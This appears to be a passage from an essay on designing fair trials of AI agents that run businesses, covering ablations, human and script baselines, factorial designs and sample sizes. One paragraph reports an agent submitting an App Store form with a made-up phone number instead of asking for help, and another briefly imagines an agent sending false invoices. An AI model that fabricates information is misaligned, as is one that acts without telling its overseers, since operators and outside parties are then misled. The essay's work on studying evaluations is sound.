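A setup trial starts with a fixed package, such as $1,000, verified accounts, a working product, a browser and a page of instructions. One group of runs gets the whole package, and each of the other groups is missing a different item. If an agent earns $400 with the working product and $50 without it, $350 of its earnings is due to whoever built the product.

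This works badly for items that an agent can't trade without, such as a bank account, because we already know it would earn nothing. For those items, it is more useful to record how many minutes a person needs to supply them.

Measuring the model's contribution also requires a fair comparison between models. Project Vend can't provide one, because the tools and the customers changed along with the model. Anthropic ran a much cleaner comparison in December 2025, described in *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents traded the belongings of 69 employees who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded without human help. Four copies of the market ran at the same time. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, while in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

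The people, goods and instructions were the same in all four markets, so the experiment could isolate the effect of the model. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Opus also got $3.64 more on average for the 44 items that it sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. That is a lot when the median price was $12. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

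Many of the employees did not notice the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. An operator's satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent trades.

Project Deal leaves out most of what makes business hard. Anthropic supplied both the customers, who were employees that had volunteered to trade, and the money they spent. Only one of the four markets led to real exchanges. Opus's advantage came partly at other people's expense. It sold items for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought them for $2.45 less, so the two effects nearly cancel out when Opus trades with Opus. An agent that profits because its rivals use weaker models will lose that profit when they upgrade.

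The software around the model also affects the result. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse inside their makers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, than in a minimal program that the researchers wrote. Each result reflects both the model and the program it ran in, so a report should name both.

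### Copying a run before each repair

The operator has to log repairs before working out what they are worth. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, logged them for an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. People stepped in five times, four times because Apple's rules or a software crash required it and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had.

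Kapoor and colleagues count only the fifth against the agent. That is reasonable for judging its ability, but all five matter for earnings, because a business whose software has crashed makes no sales, whoever is to blame.

The agent also should have asked for help when Apple's form required a phone number. Instead, it made one up, and nobody noticed until the researchers went through the log.

A log counts repairs but doesn't show what they were worth. To measure that, the operator can save a complete copy of the agent's computer, files and memory just before stepping in, then help one copy and let the other continue without help. The difference in what the two earn afterwards is the value of the help.

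This is straightforward in a simulation, where the operator can copy the customers too. A real business has only one set of customers, and two copies of the agent might send the same person contradictory emails. A practical substitute is to randomise the timing of help. When the agent asks for something, a random draw decides whether a person responds at once or a day later. Over many requests, the difference in sales shows what prompt help is worth. (Emergencies should be exempt. If an agent is sending false invoices, somebody has to stop it immediately.)

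Each side of the comparison needs several copies, because identical copies can get very different results by chance. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times from the same starting point with the same random seed. One run ended with $11.3 million, while the other two went bankrupt around day 190. If a person had fixed a small bug in only the profitable run, the fix would have seemed worth $11 million.

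Adding up the values of separate repairs won't give the value of all the help together, because a business that fails on day 3 for lack of one repair never reaches the problem on day 10 that would have needed another.

### What the shadow evaluations add

The best example of auditing long runs comes from research rather than business. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agents wrote. The Princeton-led team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without seeing their paper. The agents managed the engineering, but the graders rejected both of their papers.

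The team documented three interventions. It fixed a software bug, gave the agents an extra 24 hours, and asked them to rewrite drafts that nobody could understand. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by team members, the team also spent over a hundred hours on the logs. When the team repeated one paper with a different model and different agent software, most of the same failures appeared.

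Before sharing any results, the researchers asked 12 collaborators to predict them. Nine of the 11 who answered one question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Founders' stories would be more informative if they included predictions like these, because almost any outcome seems obvious afterwards.

The evidence is thin. It covers two papers and five runs, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they want people who disagree with them on the core team next time. The researchers did not continue a copy of either run without the extra day, so the extra day's effect is unknown.

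A trial that measures earnings wouldn't need expert graders, since customers decide whether to pay, but it would still need auditors. At 20 hours per run (a hundred hours for five runs), auditing 1,000 businesses would take 20,000 hours, so auditors would have to read a random sample of the logs rather than all of them.

### A person and a simple script as controls

None of the comparisons so far shows whether an agent is good at business. To test that, researchers should give a person the same package under the same rules. If 15 people repeated Make Me a Million-Bench and all lost money, the agents' 15 losses would be better evidence that the task is hard than that the agents are bad at business. If five of those people made a profit, the agents would look much worse.

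An agent could look ordinary or excellent depending on which people it is compared with. The chatbots that matched proficient workers in 2019 sold four times as much as inexperienced ones. Working hours also complicate the comparison, because an agent can work through the night. The fairest measure is probably profit after wages and computing costs.

Human benchmarks sometimes involve no actual person, as with the estimate that Andon Labs uses for Vending-Bench 2.

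Tannenbaum's trial did compare agents with human staff. From May to September 2026, it randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to get no sales help, a chat agent called Javo, or an agent with the same tools and appearance that ran on GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the shop's usual human staff instead. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

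The design is worth copying, but somebody independent should check the numbers. Tannenbaum founded the company that operates Javo, and doesn't claim to have registered the trial. Two of the results are hard to reconcile. Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent across all visitors, but only 8% of visitors wrote to either one, and Javo's success rate among them was 21.6% higher. Unless Javo's orders were also much larger, this small group must have produced about 78% of all revenue (16.9 ÷ 21.6). Even if every figure is right, the trial measures what a sales assistant adds to established shops that already have products and visitors, not what an agent could earn alone.

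The other control replaces the agent with a weaker model or a simple script that uses the same account. In a shop, the script might add 40% to every wholesale price and reorder whatever sells. In a fundraiser, it could be a plain donation page promoted through the same livestream. If the script earns nearly as much as the agent, most of the money came from the setup, the audience or the market.

In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues compared AI models with a script that used no language model. The script kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. It finished with $15.8 million, while the best run of the best model, Claude Fable 5, turned $1 million into $12.6 million. Since the script made more, the model's gain does not prove business talent. The script did have an advantage, though, because the researchers chose its settings by trying many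 combinations in the simulation, while each model had to learn as it went along.

### Why removing parts singly can mislead

Suppose a shop has a human salesperson and an operator who announces it to an audience. These monthly profits are invented.

| | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | $1,000 | $950 |
| No salesperson | $950 | $50 |

Removing the announcement costs the shop $50, and so does removing the salesperson. Removing both costs it $950, because either one can bring in the customers if the other is missing. Someone who tried only the single removals might therefore conclude that people contribute about $100 of the $1,000. Single removals miss most of the contribution when contributors can replace each other, as here, and count the same money twice when contributors need each other.

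A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination of contributions. Testing two contributions takes four groups of runs, and testing k takes 2ᵏ, so testing the five kinds of human help would take 32 groups.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of agent software on sets of questions. In repeated runs with a small model, an agent with only tools scored 0.233, and one with all five components scored 0.177. Prompting the tools-only agent to reflect on its work lowered its score to 0.193. When the agent also had instructions for structured reasoning, the same prompt made almost no difference (0.215 without it and 0.220 with it). Removing reflection from only one of these versions would have been misleading, because its effect depended on the agent's other components.

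Interactions may still turn out to be small. In Liu's data, adding up the components' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation between combinations. This may not hold for businesses, because the effects of an audience and a good product seem more likely to depend on each other than the effects of two paragraphs in a prompt.

Experimenters can save money by running only some of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses eight of the 16 combinations of four components, chosen so that interactions between pairs don't distort the estimate of any component's own effect. However, experimenters can't tell some of those interactions apart with this design.

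### How many runs a trial needs

Suppose that 1% of unannounced businesses make a profit, and that announcing them raises this to 3%. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of runs in each group, or arm, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004, or about 765 runs per arm. At $1,000 a run, each arm costs $765,000. The trial would produce about 8 profitable businesses in one arm and 23 in the other.

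The real cost might be lower, since a failed business doesn't always spend all its capital. The 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost $183 on average. If each business lost that much and spent another $400 on computing, as in the Bottleneck Labs trial, an arm would cost about $446,000.

A factorial design costs less because it needs fewer runs. Removing five contributions one at a time requires one full arm and five reduced arms, or 4,590 runs in total. In a factorial trial, every run includes some contributions and omits others, so each run helps measure all five. About 1,530 runs might be enough to estimate all five main effects. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size.

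Rare large wins make average earnings much harder to compare. The comparison takes about 2 × 7.85 × (s ÷ d)² runs per arm, where d is the difference in average earnings and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary. If, as before, one business in 20 makes $10,000 and the others lose $183, detecting a $300 difference would take about 860 runs per arm. If instead one business in 1,000 makes $500,000, the average is almost the same, but the trial would need about 43,600 runs per arm.

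Capping extreme results reduces this number. Tannenbaum capped the revenue that any one visitor could contribute, which is sensible for shoppers. For a fleet of businesses, however, a cap could erase the one win that made the whole fleet profitable, so it is better to report the success rate, the average and the largest win separately.

Experimenters can save much more by measuring something that happens often, such as a first sale to a stranger. Telling a 20% chance of a first sale from a 40% chance takes only 79 runs per arm. Andon Labs had just five runs per model, but four of Claude's businesses sold something and none of GPT-6.2 Astra's did. If the two models were equally likely to make a sale, a gap this wide would appear only about 5% of the time. (With three models there are three pairs to compare, so this is only suggestive.)

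A first sale is a step towards profit but doesn't guarantee it, as the losses of Claude's funeral business show. A trial that measures first sales should therefore also report the cost of getting each one.

Randomising visitors instead of businesses is cheaper still, and it works for anything customers can see. Telling a 1.7% purchase rate from a 4% rate takes about 820 visitors per version of a page. Claude's businesses spent at most about $2.63 per click, so testing the AI story on two versions of a page would cost around $4,300. This method can't measure the value of capital or repairs, because they affect the whole business.

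### A minimum reporting list

Few operators can afford hundreds of runs, but even someone with one agent and $100 can report the following:

- Every run, which the operator registers publicly before it starts. The entry should name the model, the agent software, the setup and the main outcome, and it should stay public if the run fails.
- Every source of money. Starting capital, gifts, purchases by connected people and sales to strangers each need their own line, with refunds subtracted.
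- Human minutes, both before and during the run. Kapoor and colleagues reported about eight hours of setup for their app. An operator can also charge the agent for this time, as Andon Labs does when it helps its vending machine agents, so that the cost appears in the accounts.
- Computing costs, including the time an agent spends waiting. Building and submitting the iPhone app cost $25, but checking for Apple's decision over ten days cost about $975.
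- The stopping rule, which says when the run will end and what could end it early.

An operator who can stop at any time can make almost any agent look profitable. Suppose an agent gains or loses $10 each day with equal probability, and so earns nothing on average. It has an 86% chance of being ahead at the end of at least one of the first 30 days. An operator who stops on such a day can truthfully report a profit.
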